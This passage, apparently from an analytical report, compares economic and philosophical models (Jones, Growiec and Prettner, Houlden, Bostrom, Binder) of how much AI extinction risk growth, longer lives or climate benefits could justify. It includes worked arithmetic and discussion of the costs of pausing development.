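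The calculation should compare the total chance of extinction with the AI to the total chance without it. This comparison doesn't require deciding whether to call a catastrophe an AI risk, which will often be unclear because AI will probably play some part in any future war or pandemic.

### Which assumptions matter most

The break-even risk depends most on whose lives are counted. Counting 10¹⁶ people instead of 8.2 billion lowers it by a factor of about 1.2 million, if the climate gain stays the same. The two 30% assumptions together lower it by a factor of 11, and moving from the highest death toll used here to the lowest changes it by a factor of about ten (own arithmetic). Better climate science would therefore narrow the range of break-even risks much less than agreement on how to count future people would.

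When an extinction risk from AI is weighed against other extinction risks, the most important input is AI's net effect on the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and nobody knows whether AI would raise or lower them. If it would raise them, b − c is negative, and protection from other extinction risks cannot justify accepting any extinction risk from AI, however valuable the future may be.

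## How much extinction risk economic models accept

Counting lives leaves out income, which warming would reduce and AI might greatly increase. Economists weigh income against lives using what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023; journal version 2024), uses this method to calculate how much extinction risk faster economic growth would justify. On most of his assumptions, a rich society should take only a small risk to become richer, but it could reasonably take a much larger one to make lives longer.

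### Why more money has a ceiling

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everybody and wants the highest expected total of well-being. People get well-being from consumption, meaning the goods and services they use, and death counts as zero. If c is a person's yearly consumption, with today's American average set at 1, then well-being per year is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

or ū + log c when γ is exactly 1. The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, as η did in Weitzman's argument. The constant ū fixes how good life is compared with death. It has to be there because the other term is negative whenever γ is above 1, so without ū everybody would be better off dead.

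Jones sets ū so that the formula values a year of life at $250,000, about six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000. He gets this value from the $10 million that economists typically put on preventing one death in the United States, divided by 40 for a 40-year-old with 40 years left.

With γ = 2, ū is 7 and the formula becomes u = 7 − 1/c. An average American today has a well-being of 6. Doubling her consumption raises it to 6.5, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, but her well-being stays below 7 however much she consumes (own arithmetic). There is a ceiling whenever γ is above 1, because the gains from extra consumption shrink so fast that their total is finite. With γ = 1 there is no ceiling, since every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being.

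### Running AI for a limited time

Jones's simpler model has an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year while it runs, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner decides how many years to run it. After that growth stops, and people keep what they have gained. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < growth rate

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. At the start the left side is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than 10%, so the planner turns the AI on. But a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they enjoy it more and miss the money less. The planner turns the AI off when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

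How long the AI runs depends heavily on γ. With γ = 1, it runs for 40 years and consumption rises 55-fold, at a total extinction risk of one in three. With γ = 2, it runs for 4.5 years and consumption rises by 57%, at a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, it runs for 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%. The cut-off is about 1.7%. At a yearly risk of 1.5%, the planner with γ = 1 runs the AI for less than seven years, compared with 40 years at 1% (own arithmetic).

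Jones says that the model's risk figures of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", which would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to use the model as a guide. The growth rate is also a guess, and it is probably connected to the risk. Jones points out that an AI capable of transforming living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous, so an advocate shouldn't assume the growth a superintelligence could bring while assuming only the risk a chatbot poses.

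### One decision, taken once

In Jones's richer model, the planner either builds the AI or never does, and everybody faces the whole extinction risk at once. Jones finds the break-even risk by comparing the value of the two futures, as in the formula 1 − W₀/W₁, which doesn't require a figure for the actual risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner also discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births. Together, the deaths and the discounting make each further year of well-being count about 2% less than the one before.

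The table gives his break-even risks, with a row added for γ = 1.5 (own arithmetic).

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% | 33.7% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption at γ = 2 is easy to work out by hand. Unlimited wealth raises well-being from 6 to the ceiling of 7, so the gain is 1/7 of what people would then have. But ordinary growth would bring them closer to the same ceiling anyway. Without AI, the gap of 1/c shrinks by 2% a year, and since the future also counts 2% less each year, this halves the present value of closing the gap. The break-even risk is therefore

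1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14 ≈ 7.1%

An AI that delivered only 10% growth would be worth nearly as much, because it would also bring people close to the ceiling within a few decades.

The amount of risk the planner accepts also depends heavily on γ. At γ = 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer higher values. But a planner with γ = 1.5 accepts about twice as much risk as one with γ = 2, and economists have no agreed way of choosing between the two. They mostly estimate γ from how people save and treat ordinary financial risks, and no one has observed people choosing between infinite wealth and human extinction.

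The ceiling itself may also not be fixed. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics or a telephone, so new inventions may raise the ceiling as well as bring people closer to it. If AI doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14 and immediately took everyone there from today's level of 6, the break-even risk would be 1 − 6/14, or 57% (own arithmetic). Hardly anyone could confidently predict such a change, but enthusiasts for superintelligence often seem to have something like it in mind when they describe a world beyond imagining.

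### Why longer lives justify more risk

At γ = 2, halving the death rate raises the break-even risk for fast growth from 4.9% to 29%. The lower death rate accounts for most of the 29%. An AI that halved the death rate but left growth at 2% would still have a break-even risk of about 26% (own arithmetic).

Apart from discounting, each extra year of life in Jones's model is worth as much as the one before, whereas extra consumption adds less to well-being the more people already have. Extinction takes away years of life, so longer lives offset it directly. In the simplest version, with no discounting and a constant number of births, Jones's planner would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan.

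A small cut in mortality can justify as much extinction risk as a large rise in economic growth. At γ = 2, cutting the death rate by a tenth justifies an extinction risk of about 5.2%, slightly more than raising growth from 2% to 10% does (own arithmetic). SIEPR, Jones's institute at Stanford, reports in its article on the paper, *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, that he was surprised by how much the prospect of longer lives changed the answer.

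The 29% figure still depends on strong assumptions. In the model, people face the same chance of death at every age, so a 1% annual death rate gives everyone an average of 100 more years, including people who are already 80. The model then halves that rate immediately, which adds another 100 years on average for everyone. A real AI would take time to develop treatments, and some people would die before they arrived. The figure also doesn't support accepting the risk if safer AI could deliver the same medicine.

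### What avoiding lost income is worth

Jones didn't apply his model to climate change, but it is easy to do. Suppose that γ = 2 and that, without the AI, warming permanently reduces everyone's consumption by 10%. Well-being is then 7 − 1/0.9, or about 5.889, instead of 6. If the AI would prevent the whole loss, the break-even risk is

1 − 5.889/6 ≈ 1.9%

For a small loss, the break-even risk is roughly the share of consumption lost divided by six, because a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

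This version compares two constant levels of consumption, so it ignores growth. Most climate damage will come later, when people will probably be richer and a given percentage loss will hurt them less. The second column of figures below uses the earlier assumption that consumption without climate damage will be 4.4 times today's level by 2100. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

| Permanent loss that AI prevents | Break-even risk at today's consumption | Break-even risk at 4.4 times today's consumption |
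|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 3.4% |

The first row is close to the DICE-2023 estimate, while Bilal and Känzig's estimates are above 20%. Even if warming halved incomes in 2100, preventing that would justify an extinction risk of only about 3.4% at γ = 2, because people then would still be more than twice as rich as people today.

For small losses at today's consumption, γ hardly matters. Preventing a 10% loss of consumption justifies an extinction risk of 1.8% at γ = 1 and 2.0% at γ = 3, because Jones assumes the same value for a year of life at today's consumption whatever γ is. The choice of γ matters more for people who are much richer. At 4.4 times today's consumption, preventing a 10% loss justifies a risk of 1.4% at γ = 1 but only 0.1% at γ = 3 (own arithmetic). The model also treats everyone as an average American, although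 poorer people stand to lose more well-being from warming.

Preventing all 83 million climate deaths in Bressler's estimate had a break-even extinction risk of 1%, and also preventing a 10% income loss would raise that to just under 3%. This is still no higher than the experts' median estimate of the extinction risk from AI, and it assumes severe warming and an AI that is certain to prevent all the damage. If the AI instead has a 30% chance of preventing 30% of the damage, as assumed earlier, the break-even risk falls to about 0.27%, below the superforecasters' median of 0.38% (own arithmetic).

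### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a far more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first posted in 2025. In their model, a planner can keep growth at 1.75% a year with no risk from AI, or hand control to an AI that raises growth to 30% but might kill everyone immediately. With a discount rate of 3% and γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With γ = 2 the limit is about 0.001%, and with γ = 1 it is 45%.

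At γ = 2, Jones's planner would accept a risk of extinction thousands of times larger in exchange for infinite wealth than Growiec and Prettner's would. The two models are otherwise quite similar, and nearly all of the difference comes from where they set the point at which life is worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner set it at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum (own arithmetic). The 47,000 looks like a yearly income in dollars, which would put the minimum at one dollar a year.

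That choice makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5, compared with six in Jones's model. People don't behave as if life were worth that much when they accept a dangerous job for better pay or decide whether to buy a safer car. If we keep Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but value a year of life at six years of consumption, the acceptable risk at γ = 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 16% (own arithmetic). Their 0.28% is therefore weak evidence that a reasonable planner would reject nearly all risk, because it depends heavily on an assumption about the value of life that many readers of the paper will not notice.

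They also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction after a delay. On their preferred assumptions, the planner would build it if extinction were at least 196 years away. This is the same result in another form, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, well-being 196 years from now counts for about 0.28% of its full value (own arithmetic). The planner therefore treats losing everything after that date like a 0.28% chance of losing everything today.

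In these models, a single number determines both how people value rising income over time and how willing humanity is to risk extinction. There is no obvious reason why the two should go together. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this problem and describe applying the standard formula to existential risk as "uncharted territory".

### Growth without AI

In Jones's simpler model, growth stops when the AI is turned off. This favours using the AI, since economies grew before AI existed. Houlden changed the model so that growth continues at 2% a year without AI. The AI then adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a better future, so the planner uses the AI less. With γ close to 1, the planner runs it for 15 years instead of 37, which lowers the total extinction risk from about 31% to 14% (own arithmetic). At the higher values of γ, the planner no longer turns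 it on.

The change matters much less if AI brings growth of 30% a year, because 2% is small by comparison. An advocate who wants to avoid Houlden's result therefore has to claim that AI will bring faster growth than any country has sustained.

Houlden also considered delaying AI, which neither of Jones's models allows. In his example, a six-month pause for safety work cuts the AI's yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only when γ is low and either the planner is patient or the risk falls to 0.9%. Otherwise the planner loses more from delayed growth than it gains from the safety work. These results depend on how much a pause reduces the risk, which Houlden had to guess. He also calculated the best length for a pause, but reported in August 2025 that his code had contained an error and that, once corrected, it favours pausing in more cases. Jones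 accepts that it may be right to delay AI until its risk can fall no further, and says that his calculations apply only from that point.

### People who aren't born yet

Jones's planner counts future people but discounts their well-being. The less she discounts it, the less extinction risk she accepts for greater wealth. When she barely discounts it, the highest risk she would accept for infinite consumption approaches zero, because she would be risking an enormous future to reach a level of well-being that ordinary growth would nearly reach anyway.

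The acceptable extinction risk can be much higher if AI also lengthens lives. In one of Jones's examples, with very little discounting and γ = 2, the planner accepts a 3.1% risk for infinite consumption alone, but a 91.2% risk if the AI also halves the death rate. Because the birth rate stays the same, fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being will accept almost any risk for that growth.

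In the LessWrong post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) argues that an AI able to double lifespans could surely change birth rates too, and so assumes it raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable extinction risk is then 52% if each extra person counts fully, 36% if extra people count for less as the population grows, and 8% if they count for much less. harsimony also notes that if each extra person counts fully and the population grows fast enough, the acceptable risk exceeds 100%. This result shows that the method is flawed, most likely because it treats the creation of billions of extra people as compensation for killing everyone who exists.

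Someone with a person-affecting view can avoid this problem and still get Jones's 29%. If the planner ignores everyone not yet born and discounts at 1% a year, the formula gives the same figures as in the table above, because births and discounting enter it only as a single combined rate (own arithmetic). The case for taking a large risk to lengthen lives therefore doesn't require valuing a bigger population, but it does require giving no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent, and treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the death of 10% of people.

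### Paying to lower the risk

If lives are worth as much as Jones assumes, people should also be willing to pay a great deal to make AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on reducing the danger. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

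Spending on safety is only worthwhile if it reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even so, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,400 a year for each American (own arithmetic), which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If Jones includes one future generation the size of the present population, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

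Jones then ran the model ten million times with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and how well spending works. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The possibility that money does little deserves more attention than it usually gets, since nobody knows how much safety another billion dollars would buy, and Jones had to make up the range for that too.

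Actual spending has been far below these levels. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. The total has certainly grown since, but 8.1% of American GDP would be over two trillion dollars a year (own arithmetic). Anyone who uses Jones's first paper to argue that a 4.9% risk is acceptable should also explain why people ought to accept it before they have tried to reduce it through spending.

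## Building now, waiting or never building

Making AI safer takes time as well as money, and people keep dying in the meantime. Most of the calculations so far compared building AI now with never building it, but people could also build it later, when the risk is lower. How long they should wait depends mostly on whether they are trying to save people alive today or humanity as a whole.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

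*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the AI race to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison often made by people who want to stop it. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table, but without the operation she can expect to live only a few more months. Stopping would make a roulette player safe, but it would not make people alive today safe, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. Bostrom says one could equally claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", in reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

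The retort uses "everyone dies" in two senses. If nobody builds the AI, people die one by one and their children carry on, whereas an AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom explicitly sets this difference aside in his paper, which takes a person-affecting view and counts only people who exist now.

In his simplest model, those people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would then produce medicine that keeps everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

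(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. This is the break-even formula again, 1 − W₀/W₁, with value measured in years of life. If success added only 20 years, the 1,400 would become 60 and the break-even risk would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would rise to 67%.

The 97% break-even risk depends on valuing the 1,400th year of life as much as the next one. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years today, and one of 1,400 years about 33. The break-even risk then falls to 44%, or to 15% if success adds only 20 years to life expectancy (this report's calculation).

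Extra years may also be worth less to people who already have many. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He allows for this with an estimate from health economics, on which a person would accept up to a 40% chance of death to double their lifespan. Without discounting, the same estimate lowers the 97% only to 93% (own arithmetic). But health economists study ordinary lifespans, and nobody has had to make such a choice about a life lasting many centuries.

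### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets people postpone the launch while researchers make the AI safer. The risk falls by the same percentage every year, but people keep dying at a rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to his 40 years of remaining life. The wait that gives the highest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the extinction risk of launching the AI today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is the best choice.

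The table gives some of the waits reported in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the results for a 3% discount rate in brackets.

| Extinction risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none (none) | none (none) | 6.8 months (7.5 months) |
| 20% | none (none) | 8.1 months (2.6 years) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) |
| 50% | none (29 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) |
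| 80% | 14 years (76 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. A long wait is unnecessary if the risk falls fast, and achieves little if it hardly falls at all. Never launching is best only when the risk is very high and safety work achieves almost nothing. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, never launching is already best at a risk of 50%.

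Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it gives less weight to the distant centuries that make a launch attractive. It can shorten the wait if life after AI would be much better as well as longer, since impatient people want the better life soon.

In this model, the best time to launch is often well before the AI is safe. If the risk is falling by 10% a year, people should launch as soon as it is below about 19%. Extending life to a million years instead of 1,400 would hardly change that threshold, but if success added only 20 years, they should wait until the risk was about 6% (own arithmetic). Bostrom's recommendation therefore requires something close to a cure for ageing.

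### Hurry, then pause

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build an AGI and before they release it, because researchers can then test the real system and get its help. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next 12 months, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. Over the first 16 months, the risk would fall by almost half (this report's calculation).

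If an AGI with a 5% extinction risk were ready today, the best pause would be 3.6 months. In the scenario with the slower five-year rate, it would be 1.3 years at a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. Each pause ends when Bostrom assumed that safety progress slows down. The pauses are short because he assumed that the quick gains would soon run out, and nobody has data on that yet.

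The same assumption makes it attractive to develop AGI quickly. Bostrom's advice is to build it fast and then wait before launching it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is ten years away and launching it now would carry a 20% risk. If people could speed up its development as much as they liked, the best plan would be to build it immediately and launch it 1.3 years later.

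He also models researchers testing the AI during the pause and using the results to decide when to launch. A system with a 20% extinction risk passes 80% of the time, so the tests can't reliably distinguish it from one with a 10% risk. Even so, in one scenario testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% by lengthening the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years. In other scenarios, testing shortens the pause because good results let people launch sooner.

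Bostrom lists about a dozen ways a pause could go wrong in practice, such as work moving to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a ban that lasts for ever. If computer chips keep improving during a pause, AI might also advance dangerously fast when the pause ends. He thinks the least troublesome kind is one in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra safety work, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts today's leads at a few months, which would cover little more than the first burst of progress. For a longer pause, he suggests that the United States and China could agree to stop large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

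These dangers are real, but Bostrom's own plan is also fragile. It relies on people stopping just after they have built the most valuable product in history, with rivals close behind. Anyone who doubts they would stop has a reason to favor slowing down earlier, even if safety research is less productive then.

### Objections to counting only people alive now

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the paper's omission of consent "shockingly elitist". He also objects that the paper gives no weight to future generations, and that its model measures only how long and how well people live, when they also care about other things. He suspects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, most would find the question absurd rather than answer 20% or even 1%.

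Bostrom does consider that people care about one another. An old woman might want to delay AI for her grandchildren's sake, but a young man might want to hurry it for his grandparents', and Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true among people alive today, but it leaves out anyone who wants humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died.

In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct. He argued that it might be one part of a more complex view, so it was useful to work out what it implies by itself. This is a common and legitimate way to do philosophy. But Häggström fears that policymakers will take the results as advice, and the surgery analogy is much easier to remember than the qualifications.

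Another commenter objected that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on even a slim chance of immortality, and we would probably not be here. Earlier generations had no technology that offered a realistic chance of it, so following the model would mostly have meant carrying on as before. The objection is still a good one, because we are the future people whom that reasoning would have left out.

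Another criticism starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the extinction risk could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. In the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. But the first is worse to anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

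Bostrom replied that the 97% is only the level of risk above which a launch would lower life expectancy, not a risk he meant as acceptable, and that the model leaves out much that matters, including fairness. He added that there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to progress. These points are fair, but his more elaborate models still add up risk to the existing population in the same way, and some of their best launch dates come when the extinction risk is around 20%.

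Even a little concern for future people changes the result a lot. In the version without discounting, if the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current level, the best plan for people alive today is to launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future people, they could wait another 13 years and launch at a risk of 16% (own arithmetic).

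Other forum critics questioned the model's assumption that everyone would get the life-extending medicine if AI development succeeded, since whoever controls a superintelligence might keep the medicine for themselves. They also objected that the model treats death as the worst outcome, when an AI could leave people alive in misery.

Medicine may also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they might reasonably wait 50 years for a safer AI, because their risk of dying in that time would be lower than it now is over ten years. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, though it matters as much as many of the quantities he varies in his tables. If AI under human direction can extend lives, it can provide some of the benefit that makes superintelligence seem urgent, which is a reason to wait.

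### Waiting for humanity's sake

The result changes when the aim is to prevent human extinction. Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder from 2021 that asks when to launch a superintelligence if it would protect humanity from every other danger. Humanity has to survive the wait and then survive the launch, so

chance of success = chance of surviving the wait × (1 − AI risk at launch)

Waiting another year to launch is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the AI is safe by a larger percentage than it lowers the chance that humanity survives other risks until launch. The right time to launch is when another year of waiting would no longer meet that condition.

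Suppose that the AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a fifth every year, while the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, about what Ord's estimates for all dangers other than AI imply. The first year of waiting lowers the AI risk by two percentage points and adds about a tenth of a point of background risk. After 13 years the AI risk is 0.55%, and another year still removes slightly more risk than it adds. After 14 years, waiting longer adds more risk than it removes. Launching then gives a total extinction risk of about 1.8%, compared with 10% for launching at once (own arithmetic).

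The table shows how the best wait changes with the yearly risk people face while they wait (own arithmetic).

| Yearly risk while waiting | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 24 years | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 14 years | 0.4% |
| 1% | 4 years | 4% |
| 2.5% | none | 10% |

The last row describes an individual whose yearly chance of death is 2.5%, the rate in Bostrom's model. For her, the harm from even the first year of waiting outweighs the benefit. She and the planner trying to save humanity can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree by 14 years about when to launch it.

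But a 2.5% annual chance of dying is too high for the average person over the next few years. It would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. The average person has about 40 years left, and most of their risk of dying comes near the end of that time. About 0.76% of the population now dies each year, and at roughly that rate the best wait for people alive today is four or five years instead of zero (own arithmetic). Bostrom's tables exaggerate the harm of short delays for the same reason.

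Binder's rule assumes that nearly all the value of the future comes after a successful launch, so the years before it hardly count. This makes people less willing to wait. Bostrom's formula counts those years, but for the same individual it still gives a wait of only about five weeks, because the 1,400 years that success would add outweigh everything else. If success added only 20 years, the wait would be nearly five years (own arithmetic).

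The assumption matters most for the choice never to build. If the background risk never falls, humanity will die out sooner or later, so in Binder's model even a very dangerous AI is eventually better than none. But at a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last 1,000 more years on average, and those years have no value in the model. Suppose AI could never be made safer than a 60% extinction risk, and success would double humanity's expected future to 2,000 years. Building it would leave an average of 800 years, compared with 1,000 if it were never built (own arithmetic). People might also find other ways to lower the background risk during those 1,000 years.

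### Keeping options open

In Binder's model, people wait because the AI improves, but they might also wait because they will know more later. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible choices such as building on a wilderness. They showed that if better information is on its way, the expected benefits of an irreversible project have to more than cover its expected costs to justify starting now. People who wait can use the new information to decide whether to build, which they can't do once the wilderness is gone.

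A small example shows how this applies to AI. Give today's world a value of 1, and suppose that an AI has a 90% chance of doubling that value and a 10% chance of killing everyone. Building it now has an expected value of 1.8, which is much better than never building it. Now suppose that a few years of research would reveal whether the AI is deadly, and that the delay would reduce the value of a successful AI by 0.05. If people wait and then build only a safe AI, the expected value is

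0.9 × 1.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.855

so waiting beats both building now and never building. The advantage depends on how good the research is. If it recognised a deadly AI only half the time, the expected value of waiting would be 1.805, hardly better than building now (own arithmetic). A calculation that shows AI to be better than no AI is therefore not yet a reason to build it today.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to technologies like generative AI. In their model, society learns about the dangers over time and can't fully reverse the damage after a disaster. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster if no disaster occurs. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose. This counts against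 the argument that we should hurry to build superintelligence because its promise is enormous.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. About 62 million people die every year, and those who die during a pause lose any chance of being saved by AI built after it. Bostrom also fears that a temporary ban might become permanent. But a later generation could still lift the ban, so it would not be irreversible in the way extinction is.

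### What a delay would cost the climate

The surgery argument is about ageing and disease, and it is much weaker when the benefit is a stable climate. The World Health Organization's figure of 250,000 climate deaths a year is about 0.4% of all deaths. An AI that prevented all of them and did nothing else would add about two months to the 40 years in Bostrom's model, so the break-even extinction risk would be 0.4% instead of 97%. If the AI had a 30% chance of preventing 30% of those deaths, as assumed earlier, the break-even risk would be about 1 in 2,800 (own arithmetic).

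The climate death toll could grow much larger. Bressler's model gives more than four million deaths a year at 4°C of warming, equal to over 6% of current annual deaths from all causes (own arithmetic). But the world would not reach 4°C until late in the century, if at all, which leaves time to look for a safer remedy than building AI now. Bostrom's way of counting also leaves out victims who are not born yet.

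Stern and colleagues' highest estimate is that AI could cut emissions by 5.4 billion tonnes a year. If a ten-year delay in building superintelligence meant losing all of those cuts, an extra 54 billion tonnes would go into the air. The IPCC's best estimate is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C, so the delay would add about 0.02°C (own arithmetic, treating all the gases as carbon dioxide). This is probably too high, because Stern and colleagues' estimate is for AI roughly like today's, which companies could go on using during the delay.

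Superintelligence might do far more than that, for example by making clean steel, cement and aviation fuel cheap enough to replace the polluting versions everywhere. If it could end emissions altogether, ten years of delay would add the 0.2°C or so estimated earlier, ten times as much. But if it also made removing carbon dioxide from the air affordable, the damage from a delay would be easier to repair, since people could remove the extra carbon later, although they couldn't bring back the reefs or people lost in the meantime.

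The average increase in deaths per degree between Bressler's totals for 2.4°C and 4.1°C makes it possible to compare these delays with extinction risk. At that rate, an extra 0.02°C would cause about one million deaths by 2100, and an extra 0.2°C about nine million. In a population of 8.2 billion, extinction risks of about 0.01% and 0.1% would cause the same numbers of expected deaths. If ten years of safety work lowered the extinction risk from 3% to 2.8%, it would save more lives in expectation than would be lost by delaying the climate benefits, even for a superintelligence that could end all emissions (own arithmetic).

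Waiting would do far more harm if superintelligence could cure ageing, as some people hope. At the present rate, about 620 million people, or 7.6% of everyone alive, will die in the next ten years. If an AI launched today would have saved nearly all of them, a ten-year delay would have to lower the extinction risk by about 7.6 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive now. That is about 70 times the reduction needed to make up for the climate harm from the delay (own arithmetic).

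## Whether expected value should settle a bet on everyone's survival

Nearly every calculation of acceptable risk so far assumes that expected value is the right rule for this choice. People usually defend the rule by saying that it works well over many choices and keeps them consistent. Extinction undermines the first defence and leaves the second weaker than it looks.

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. About 100 will burn that year, and the company can set its prices based on that average. Someone who owns only one house can't rely on the average. Humanity is in the owner's position when it risks extinction, except that nobody would be left to rebuild.

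The argument from consistency applies even to a bet made only once. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet a few conditions chooses as if they gave each outcome a number and maximised the average. The most disputed condition is independence. If you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B, provided the other 50% is the same in both cases. People who violate it may accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

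But the theorem doesn't determine which numbers to use. Someone can consistently think that a world twice as rich is only slightly better than ours, and refuse any large risk to get it. Consistency alone therefore can't show that a risk of extinction is worth taking.

### The same risk again and again

Häggström warns that anyone who accepts a 2% extinction risk for one AI model will presumably accept it for the next, and for rival companies' models too. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is

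0.98ⁿ

which is 50.3% after 34 releases, 49.3% after 35 and 13% after 100 (own arithmetic).

Expected value can favour every one of those releases. Suppose each successful model makes the world 5% better, and extinction counts as zero. The break-even risk is then about 4.8%, so a 2% risk passes the test every time. After 100 successes the world would be about 130 times as good as at the start. The expected value of making all 100 releases is therefore about 17 times the starting value, even though the chance that everyone dies along the way is 87% (own arithmetic).

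It is hard to believe that life could become 130 times as good. With γ = 2 in Jones's model, even unlimited wealth raises well-being only from 6 to 7. If we ignore ordinary growth, that gain justifies a total extinction risk of 1/7, or about 14%. Eight releases, each with a 2% risk of extinction, would exceed that total (own arithmetic).

Anyone who has a limit should therefore apply it to the whole series of releases. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, the risk from each could be at most about 1 in 1,700. The limit would also have to cover all developers together, since five companies that each took a 2% risk would together create a risk of almost 10% (own arithmetic).

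However, the risk per release might not stay at 2%. If each release carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never reach 4%. Survival is also evidence of safety. Suppose there is an even chance that all releases are harmless and an even chance that each carries a 4% risk. The first release still has a 2% risk, but the chance of surviving 35 releases is 62%, and the risk from the next one would then be only about 0.8% (own arithmetic). This reasoning is less reassuring if the models keep getting more capable, because surviving weaker models is poor evidence that stronger ones are safe.

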